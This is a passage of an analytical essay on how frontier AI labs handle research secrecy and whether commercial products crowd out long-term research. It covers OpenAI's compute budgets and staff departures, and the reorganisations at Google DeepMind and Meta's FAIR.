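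On the podcast, Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said encryption was something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the unnamed sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

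The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. An unpublished weakness helps it break into foreign systems until other countries replace the affected ones. Its public call for everyone to upgrade suggests it put defence first this time, but if it had a right to see results privately before anyone else, it would be hard to check whether it did so in future.

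### Signs of the real reason

Outsiders can judge a lab's claim that it withheld a result for safety partly by whom the lab told privately. If a result is dangerous, somebody needs it to prepare, such as the maker of a flawed product, a government agency or independent specialists. OpenAI let outside researchers study the full GPT-2, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government. The Financial Times' account of DeepMind's embargo mentions no outsiders who received the strategic papers early. Private disclosure doesn't prove good motives, since SSI showed its research to Nvidia to attract an investment. It is stronger evidence when the recipient can act on the danger and has no stake in the lab's success.

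The reason for secrecy also affects when it should end. Commercial value fades with time, so a fixed delay such as DeepMind's six months suits a company that wants a head start. Danger usually ends with an event, such as when a flaw is fixed. A safety delay can still have a deadline, as Project Zero's does, to make sure the fix happens. OpenAI ended its GPT-2 delay after nine months, but it has never published the details it left out of the GPT-4 report, although the model is now far behind the frontier and the safety reason must have weakened. Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publishing the cryptographic weaknesses. They could promise to publish them once most important systems have moved to the new standards.

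What else a lab withholds may be the clearest sign of its motives. A lab that withholds instructions for making a pathogen but publishes its cheaper ways of training models is probably worried about danger. A lab that withholds both and cites safety each time is harder to believe. The cryptography announcement is ambiguous because "methods" could mean the mathematical attack or how the researchers got a model to find it. Criminals would want the attack, while competitors would pay for the way of running the model, which might work just as well in chemistry or chip design.

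What a lab withholds doesn't always reveal its motive. Bostrom argues that a cheaper way of training models is itself a danger if it helps careless competitors catch up. A lab that accepts this argument has a sincere safety reason to hide the same things a purely commercial lab would hide. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, which were meant to avoid helping other developers, fit either motive, though METR's evaluators had seen the evidence themselves.

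## OpenAI: do products crowd out long-term research?

People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how its products have affected its research. Some say that customers want a better chatbot every few months, so chips keep going to that work instead of to research that may take years to produce results. Others say that customers, and the investors they attract, pay for far more long-term research than OpenAI could have afforded as a charity. Both views could be right. If a lab's budget grows tenfold while the share for long-term research halves, the lab spends five times as much on that research, but the people doing it may still feel that they are losing out to products.

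OpenAI is a good test because it began with no products and now serves around a billion people.

### From charity to company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with announced pledges of $1 billion, though donors eventually gave only about $130 million. For its first few years it sold no products. Its researchers taught programs to play the video game Dota 2, trained a robot hand to manipulate a cube, and published most of what they learned.

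In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes the purpose more briefly as scaling up research and deployment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI sought investors to pay for research more than a year before it sold access to GPT-3, which suggests that its leaders at first saw business as a means to research.

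OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". By 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of them paying, according to TechSpot.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders own ordinary stock, so their profits are no longer capped. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

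The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, so on paper it could protect research that other shareholders would cut. But almost all of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people set the charity's goals and decide what the company can afford. The 2025 plan made one exception, for Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and called for a second within a year.

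In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. It filed a confidential draft prospectus on 8 June, but by mid-July it had not committed to a listing date, according to PitchBook (2026). Its advisers had reportedly offered a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027, and Sam Altman would not lower the target. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI to undo its conversion to a for-profit business. A judge dismissed the case after a jury found that he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported.

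### Compute credits and a "code red"

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times also ran the full story, as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that executives had recently often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had granted too little to test whether an idea worked. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One former senior employee said that anyone outside the main projects "always felt like a second-class citizen".

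A small grant can do as much damage as a refusal, because a researcher who can test an idea only on small models can't produce the results that would justify asking for more.

Competition had become fiercer in the months before the report. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent tests. OpenAI had earlier trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks market pressure is the likely reason, because scaling up the newer training methods would have taken longer.

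The most prominent person to leave was Jerry Tworek, who had helped build GPT-4 and led the team working on reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had turned down his requests for more compute and staff. The dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing type of language model was more promising.

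In an April podcast interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki agreed that continual learning was the goal but was puzzled by the suggestion that OpenAI was neglecting it. He argued that language models already learn from what they read during a task, and that further training makes them better at it. He also said that OpenAI sets aside a large block of compute for the methods it expects to scale furthest, even when smaller projects could use some of it sooner.

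Such a rule protects long-term work from a stream of small product improvements, but it also leaves fewer resources for a researcher who doubts the chosen methods. The disagreement was therefore at least partly about which of two long-term approaches to back, and a lab with no customers would have had to make the same choice. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because its leaders thought other lines of work would progress faster. Product pressure is still hard to rule out in Tworek's case, because the approach Pachocki prefers is also the one that earns the money.

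Two other departures in the Financial Times' report are weaker evidence that products crowd out long-term research. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. Vallone has not given her own reasons for leaving. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, and TechBriefly reports that his farewell message described a growing tension between careful analysis and promoting the company. Both cases suggest commercial pressure on research, but neither involved work that might take years to produce results. Vallone was working on a product already on sale, and Cunningham was worried about independence.

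Researchers were also returning to OpenAI, including several prominent staff who left Thinking Machines in the month that Tworek resigned. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that money was the main reason, and Fortune suggested that access to compute was another. It also explained that when established labs complain of being "compute constrained", they mean that they lack the capacity for blue-sky research. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for lack of compute will have trouble finding more at a start-up.

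### Sora and OpenAI for Science

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its app for making short videos. It wanted to concentrate its staff and compute on fewer things, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app had peaked at about a million users before falling below 500,000, and cost roughly $1 million a day to run, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*.

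OpenAI also broke up OpenAI for Science, a group that Kevin Weil founded to speed up scientific research with AI. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the group's work would move into the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure. Weil and Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced on 17 April that they were leaving (Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026)). A day earlier, Weil's group had released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery.

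The Next Web described these changes as the end of exploratory projects that did not contribute directly to the core business. That description fits OpenAI for Science better than Sora, which was an unsuccessful consumer product. OpenAI told Axios that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world to help robots carry out real tasks. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* calls this a move to longer-term projects. If OpenAI keeps to the plan, closing Sora will have shifted people from a product to long-term research. But it freed few chips, since at $1 million a day the app would have used less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

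Peebles said, according to Quartz, that research like Sora's needs insulation from a company's core product priorities. But in a note that The Verge quoted, he also thanked Altman, Pachocki and other leaders for letting his team pursue ideas away from the "mainline roadmap". He added that Sora could not have happened anywhere but OpenAI. People are usually polite when they resign, so his thanks are probably weaker evidence than his warning.

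### What OpenAI spends on research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the Financial Times' account. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He described hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves, on questions "beyond any single product". He also argued that putting research into real use strengthens it by speeding up feedback.

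OpenAI has not published the figures behind this claim. However, the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its accounts for 2024 and 2025, which TechSpot summarised.

| OpenAI's accounts, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue, mainly running models for users | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
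| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Spending on research and development grew about two and a half times in a year, to a level no charity could have matched. But its share of operating costs (revenue plus the operating loss) fell from about 63% to 56%, while spending on sales and marketing grew fivefold.

The accounts also weaken the claim that customers pay for the research. In 2025 OpenAI spent $13.2 billion on serving its customers and winning new ones, slightly more than those customers paid. Investors and earlier savings therefore paid for all of the research. OpenAI has argued that habitual use of its products makes income more predictable and so "supports long-term investment". In 2025 the income supported such investment only because investors expected it to grow much larger.

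Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and $1.8 billion on compute to run models for users. Only about a tenth of the R&D money went on final training runs. These estimates cover only compute. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI had spread one research bill over several years.

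Spending on R&D compute then rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but its share of total compute spending fell from nearly three-quarters to roughly half. The 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion is roughly triple that of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even if R&D's share fell further, to a third, R&D would still get nearly twice as much money as in 2025.

### Research compute is not long-horizon research

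A large R&D budget does not necessarily mean that a lab does much long-term research, because R&D compute includes work on the next model it plans to sell. OpenAI's accounts do not record how soon anyone expects an experiment to be useful.

A simple formula shows how far apart the two quantities may be. Let R be the fraction of all compute that goes to R&D, t the fraction of R&D compute that goes to final training runs, and h the fraction of the remainder that goes to long-horizon work. The long-horizon share of all compute is then

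L = R × (1 − t) × h.

In 2024, R was about 0.74 and t about 0.1, so L was about 0.66h. Long-horizon research could have taken more than half of OpenAI's compute that year only if it made up at least three-quarters of the work outside final training runs. For 2025, with R at 0.5 and t unchanged, L was 0.45h, which is below half even if every experiment was long-horizon.

Chen may have meant a majority of the research compute, or he may count training a frontier model as foundational research. OpenAI's division of compute could also have changed by early 2026, when he spoke, and Epoch's even split is approximate. But if he meant all of OpenAI's compute, and used "long-term research" in its usual sense, his claim is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

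Spending is an imperfect measure of research in other ways. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between them. Experiments therefore make up a smaller share of computation than of spending. Some important ideas also cost very little to test; AlexNet was trained on two graphics processors. A lab could do excellent long-horizon research with a small L, or spend a large L on a single favoured method.

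Pachocki gave a reason why long-term research is hard to separate from product work. A research director normally tries not to worry too much about the current model's quality, he said, but OpenAI's models now do so much of the research that their quality helps determine its pace. The company was aiming for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a better coding tool speeds up every experiment, then improving it this quarter also helps long-term research. This argument may well be right, but it suits a company that sells coding tools, which is a reason to ask for evidence.

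### 372 mathematical problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an unreleased frontier model. About 63% of the problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions for special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Forty-two percent of the problems have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

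One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8. It follows that the number of primes below *x* differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly

x^(7/8).

Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a sliver that keeps narrowing. Another paper proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

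Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the zeta result. It is basic science from a company with around a billion users, so products have plainly not crowded out all such work at OpenAI.

But the release tells us little about how much of its budget OpenAI spends on this kind of work, because the results cost so little. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model tried about 4,000 problems. If each attempt had cost $1,000, the total would have been $4 million, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more than the others.

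OpenAI did not need a separate mathematics programme either. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explained that the company tests models on open research problems while developing them. An earlier test of this kind had produced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Pachocki said mathematics had long guided the development of reasoning models because its problems can be as hard as anyone likes and still have definite answers. By April the company was putting more weight on how useful its next models would be in the real world.

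The theorems were therefore a by-product of building a model that OpenAI intends to release. They support Pachocki's confidence in language models and the argument that a commercial lab can produce basic science. They don't help in judging what happened to researchers with other ideas, because nobody has tried Tworek's alternative on the same scale.

### Bell Labs and the economics of corporate science

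Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the usual example of a business that paid for long-term research. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon, who worked there, published his theory of information the following year. AT&T had a regulated monopoly on most American telephone service, and telephone charges paid for the labs. The company could wait many years for a return because no competitor was likely to take its customers. Even so, most of the labs' staff developed equipment for the telephone network rather than doing basic research.

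The US government broke up AT&T in 1984. Over the next quarter of a century, Bell Labs passed to companies that faced more competition, and in 2008 its owner at the time, Alcatel-Lucent, pulled out of basic physics. Bell Labs had done long-term research while it had customers, and the risk of losing them may have done more to end that research than having them did, although the owners also ran into financial trouble.

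Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer tested a more exact version of this idea in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021). They argued that a company gains when it turns its own science into inventions and loses when competitors do so. Their data covered about 800,000 scientific papers by companies between 1980 and 2015, along with the patents that cited those papers. If a company's own patent cites one of its papers, the company has probably used the science. If a competitor's patent cites it, the competitor probably has. In simplified form, the relation they estimated was

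research = a + b × own use + c × rivals' use + error,

where research means the number of papers a company publishes. They found that *b* was positive and *c* negative, meaning that companies did more research when they used it themselves and less when competitors used it. They also found that companies which became more sensitive to rivals' use of their science were likely to cut the share of research in their R&D budgets.

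Both forces are strong at OpenAI. It can put a new training method into ChatGPT within months, much faster than AT&T could rebuild a telephone network, so it has a good reason to pay for research. But competitors can use the method almost as quickly once they learn of it.

The finding about a company's own use also helps explain which research loses support. OpenAI can use better language models in everything it sells, so research on them should get more support than work on image generation or unfamiliar learning methods. This roughly matches what the ten employees described, and it can happen even while total research spending rises.

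The estimate measures research by published papers, so a company that did just as much research but kept it secret would appear to have cut back. This weakness matters a great deal for AI. OpenAI stopped describing how it trained its main models in 2023, so a count of its papers would exaggerate any decline in its research.

Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the company's advantage had moved from research to user behaviour. People who are used to ChatGPT are slow to leave, she argued, even if another model is better. If she is right, OpenAI may gain some of the security that AT&T had. It could then wait longer for research to produce results, but it could also do without the research more easily.

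### Figures that would settle the question

OpenAI probably has most of the necessary records, since its executives decide on requests for compute credits. The most useful figure would be the amount of compute and staff time given each year, starting before ChatGPT, to projects that nobody expected to improve a product for at least three years. OpenAI would have to classify each project by what people expected when they approved it, because any project that succeeds looks practical afterwards. A fall in the total amount after 2022 would be strong evidence that products had displaced long-term research. If the total rose but fell as a share of all compute and staff time, each side would be partly right, and they would be disagreeing about how much long-term research is enough.

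OpenAI could also compare the chips researchers requested with what they got, both for language models and for other work, before and after the code red of December 2025. It would need to separate proposals refused because reviewers thought them scientifically weak from those reviewers liked but had no chips for. Tworek's supporters and Pachocki would presumably classify Tworek's requests differently, so someone outside the dispute should review a sample. A count of long-term projects that lost their chips shortly before a product launch would be harder to dispute.

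A public prospectus would probably not contain any of this. Anthropic's prospectus shows how it divides compute between R&D and customers, but not the time horizon of the R&D. An outside evaluator with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could check the totals without naming the projects or describing their methods.

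## DeepMind and FAIR: can a research institute last inside a product company?

OpenAI had to find investors and customers to pay for its research. DeepMind and FAIR each belonged to a company that already earned billions from advertising, and for about ten years neither institute had to sell anything itself. That made them the most likely places in the industry for long-term research to last. Both lost much of their freedom between 2022 and 2026, but DeepMind gained chips and staff in the process, while FAIR mostly lost them.

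### DeepMind before ChatGPT

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million, and Hassabis continued to run it from London, according to Cai's Reuters story *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. The founders reportedly made Google agree to set up an ethics board and to keep their technology out of weapons.

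DeepMind picked hard problems with a clear test of success. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2020 AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, did far better than its rivals in a blind test against shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet released. Google used some of DeepMind's work, such as a speech generator and software that saved energy in its data centres, but outsiders paid for almost none of it. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed that year. DeepMind made a profit in 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on how much Alphabet chose to pay it.

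The founders understood how much they depended on Google's goodwill. For years they negotiated for more independence, and one proposal was a legal structure like those non-profits use. They argued that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google had bought DeepMind, covered its losses and expected to need its work, so it had little reason to give up control, and the founders' only leverage was the threat of leaving.

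### The merger with Google Brain

Google had a second AI lab, Google Brain, in California. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, co-founded it in 2011, and its researchers worked much more closely with product teams than DeepMind's did. They improved Google Translate and built TensorFlow, a rival to PyTorch. Several of the transformer's inventors also worked there. By 2022 Brain and DeepMind were each training large language models, with separate teams and chip allocations.

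Google tolerated the duplication until ChatGPT threatened its search business. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the two labs into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist. The merger seemed to favour DeepMind, whose founder led the combined lab and whose name survived, but Hassabis also took on responsibility for the product Google needed most urgently. Briefly's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI* describes him as "thrust into the belly of the beast" after years of seeking independence.

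The lab released the first Gemini model that December. Google moved the Gemini app team into the lab in 2024 and the team that serves outside developers in early 2025. Hassabis was soon managing more than 6,000 people by Briefly's count, and many of them had never worked in a research institute.

The change eventually affected DeepMind's best-known scientists. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other work over the previous year, including Gemini projects, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had joined a team formed to improve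 Gemini's coding before announcing in June that he was leaving for Anthropic.

In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, who co-founded the blind test, pointed out that other groups had taken the work forward. Both have a point, because a lab has to close finished projects to make room for new ones.

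The break-up is less revealing than a remark by Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme. He told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project, and that "the strategy has evolved". The lab is now also building general systems, based on Gemini, that help scientists in many fields and may later automate parts of their work. These systems could be more useful than another AlphaFold, but they also tie the science programme to the product, because scientists who work with Gemini need it to be good and have to explain why if they want to try something else.

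### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and took the new post of chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to run Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, with responsibility for Gemini, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Google appointed no new chief executive of DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis presented the move as a chance for Hassabis to shape the arrival of AGI.

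Dean left the same day to start a company with three other senior researchers, including Oriol Vinyals, who had co-led Gemini. Dean, who had founded the more commercial of Google's two labs, told the New York Times that outside a listed company they could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

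The change was less sudden than it looked. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that he had been handing over responsibility for Gemini for at least a year, that nobody forced him out, and that he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (Peers) goes further and reports that Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Hassabis's message said Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while".

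A source told Cai that senior leaders in Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells access to Gemini, welcomed the appointment and expected it to make Gemini more product-oriented. Reuters had earlier reported complaints from people who had worked with Hassabis that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, and that he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. His allies inside Google denied that he neglected the business.

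### Staff accounts and Google's denial

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports explanations of the lab's difficulties from three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee. The clearest sign of trouble was Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google unveiled in May and promised for June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model when Hassabis stepped aside.

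The engineers blamed the delays on a decision made a year earlier. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, and gave coding too little priority. Competitors' coding tools then became the basis for agents that do many kinds of office work. A DeepMind employee who worked on training models gave much the same account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*.

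If the engineers are right, DeepMind fell behind because it focused on the wrong product, not because it did too much science. That weakens the case for tying it more closely to Google's businesses, since one of them caused the distraction. The complaint that Hassabis cared more about science may still be fair, because a leader more focused on running Gemini might have noticed the mistake sooner. One engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office, though Google said he was often in London and regularly visited California.

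Competitors then hired some of the lab's best people. Within two days in June, Noam Shazeer, another of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI and Jumper announced his move to Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reported. Employees told Nolan that researchers were leaving partly because they were tired of being behind, and partly to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. A Google research institute can't easily match the appeal of pre-IPO shares, however much freedom it offers, because Alphabet has been public since 2004.

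Staff also objected to Google's work for the military. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at the lab for more than two years, resigned. In May a group of staff in London began campaigning for union recognition, which Google declined to grant voluntarily. Fewer people probably left over the contract than for money, but the contract is the clearest evidence that the founders' original conditions now do little to constrain Google.

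Google disputed much of this. A spokesperson told Nolan that power was not moving to California, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Google told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted them. Those figures are compatible with the employees' account, because losing a few prominent researchers, such as Shazeer and Jumper, barely changes the overall departure rate.

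The dispute about autonomy is harder to settle. Hassabis had also reported to Pichai, so the reporting line did not change, and the missing title may mean little. But the three engineers saw the reorganisation as another step in a gradual loss of independence, and the person who now decides what frontier research to fund is also responsible for the Gemini app. FutureSearch put a 75% chance on Google DeepMind still being a distinct unit under a senior vice president at the end of 2027, but it could remain one and still have its research agenda set by the needs of the product.

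### Gemini 4

Google recovered quickly. On 30 September, eight weeks after the reorganisation, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new flagship model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 53 on a combined index of tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and up from 30 for Google's last model above its smaller Flash range. Argon improved most where Google had been weakest. On Terminal Bench 4, which tests whether a model can complete tasks through a computer's command line, it scored 57%, compared with 4% for the older model.

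Argon went on general release on 13 October. Three days later FutureSearch graded its August forecast and found that the release had come five months before the early end of its range. On 28 October Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, nine points above Argon. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent it performed about as well as Anthropic's best models at roughly half the cost per task.

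Most of the causes were in place before the reorganisation. Google said on 21 July that it had begun pre-training Gemini 4, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini Flash prices* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data, and engineers have to settle the model's design and much of its data before it starts. The effort to improve coding began even earlier. By April Google had assembled a coding "strike team", with Kavukcuoglu and co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

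The new structure could still have affected the later stages of training, when engineers teach a model to carry out tasks, because eight weeks is long enough to change priorities there. But by several accounts, the man who took charge in August had already been running Gemini for months, so if his leadership explains Argon's success, it must also explain some of the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Compute rose as well. In July Pichai said that Google was putting a lot of its compute into Gemini 4 and that its first priority in allocating its own chips was to stay at the frontier, according to 9to5Google. He told a podcast in October that Google Cloud was giving up short-term revenue to free chips for frontier research, as 龙 reports in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* had concluded the opposite in August, that the head of Google Cloud had won the fight for compute.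 Pichai was defending himself against the charge that Google had given up on the frontier, so he had a reason to emphasise the lost revenue. Gemini 4 suggests, though, that the lab got the compute it needed.

According to Decrypt, Google attributed Argon's better-than-expected score to both more compute and organisational investment, without saying how much each contributed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's research from using AI. But in an interview published in late November, Kavukcuoglu said that using AI models to build their successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress.

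Timing also makes the reorganisation hard to judge. Companies reorganise when things are going badly, and one engineer told Nolan that a "huge reorg", with a reallocation of compute and priorities, was Google's usual response to failure. A lab at an unusually low point will often improve afterwards whatever its managers do. Google had led the field with Gemini 3 only nine months before Hassabis stepped aside, and the leading labs often overtake one another. The next generation of Gemini will be a better test, if the new leadership plans and staffs it from the start. Even that would only show whether Google has built a good product lab, not whether a scientist at DeepMind could still get five years and a large supply of chips for a problem unrelated to Gemini.

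### FAIR and its competitor for chips

LeCun began running FAIR in December 2013, after getting Facebook to promise that the lab could publish openly. He kept his professorship at New York University, and FAIR opened offices in New York, in Paris and at Facebook's headquarters in California. Unlike DeepMind, FAIR had never been a separate company with its own accounts and chief executive.

Besides PyTorch, FAIR's researchers built Faiss, which searches huge collections for similar items, and a system that translates between 200 languages. Cicero, a 2022 system that plays the board game Diplomacy, placed in the top tenth of human players who had played more than one game. Segment Anything, released in 2023, picks out objects in photographs. FAIR researchers also made the first Llama model. Facebook used FAIR's work for translation and for detecting banned content, but its advertising income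 didn't depend on any particular paper.

FAIR began to lose its separateness in June 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, when Meta placed it inside Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets. The more serious change came in February 2023, when Mark Zuckerberg created a product group for generative AI. The group took over Llama, so FAIR now had to compete for chips with a team that had launch dates to meet. The Information reported that year on disputes over computing power among Meta's AI researchers. The first Llama paper had 14 authors. By 2025 only three of them still worked at Meta, and two of the others had co-founded Mistral.

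Meta also gave up protein research, three years before DeepMind dispersed the AlphaFold team. FAIR scientists had used a language model to predict the shapes of more than 600 million proteins, mostly from microbes, and put the results online. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Meta had disbanded the group as it turned towards commercial AI. Marks said that AlphaFold was already done, but the Meta group's work was not, and some of its members founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, to continue it.

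In April 2025 former employees told Fortune that FAIR was dying slowly and that the product group got more of the compute. LeCun instead called it a new beginning, because another team had taken over language models and FAIR could return to long-term research. His argument makes sense if the institute keeps enough chips to pursue its own ideas. A separate product group can shield researchers from product work, but managers may also send new chips there first.

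### Llama 4 and Meta Superintelligence Labs

The product group released two Llama 4 models that same month, and developers were disappointed. Meta had advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but it had entered a version tuned for conversation. The version developers could download ranked far lower. Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the series. In January 2026, after leaving the company, LeCun told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions for different tests and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

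Zuckerberg responded in June 2025 by creating Meta Superintelligence Labs. He hired Alexandr Wang to lead it as part of a deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI, which prepares training data. The new organisation included FAIR, the product teams and TBD Lab, a small new group that would build the next frontier models. FAIR was supposed to supply ideas for TBD Lab's training runs. LeCun, a well-known sceptic of language models, now worked under Wang, whom Zuckerberg had hired to build better ones.

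On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and its AI product and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. FAIR had not built Llama 4, so its researchers were losing jobs in a reorganisation that followed another group's failure. That month The Information reported that Meta had added a further review before FAIR could publish, and that the change had angered some staff. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to found AMI Labs.

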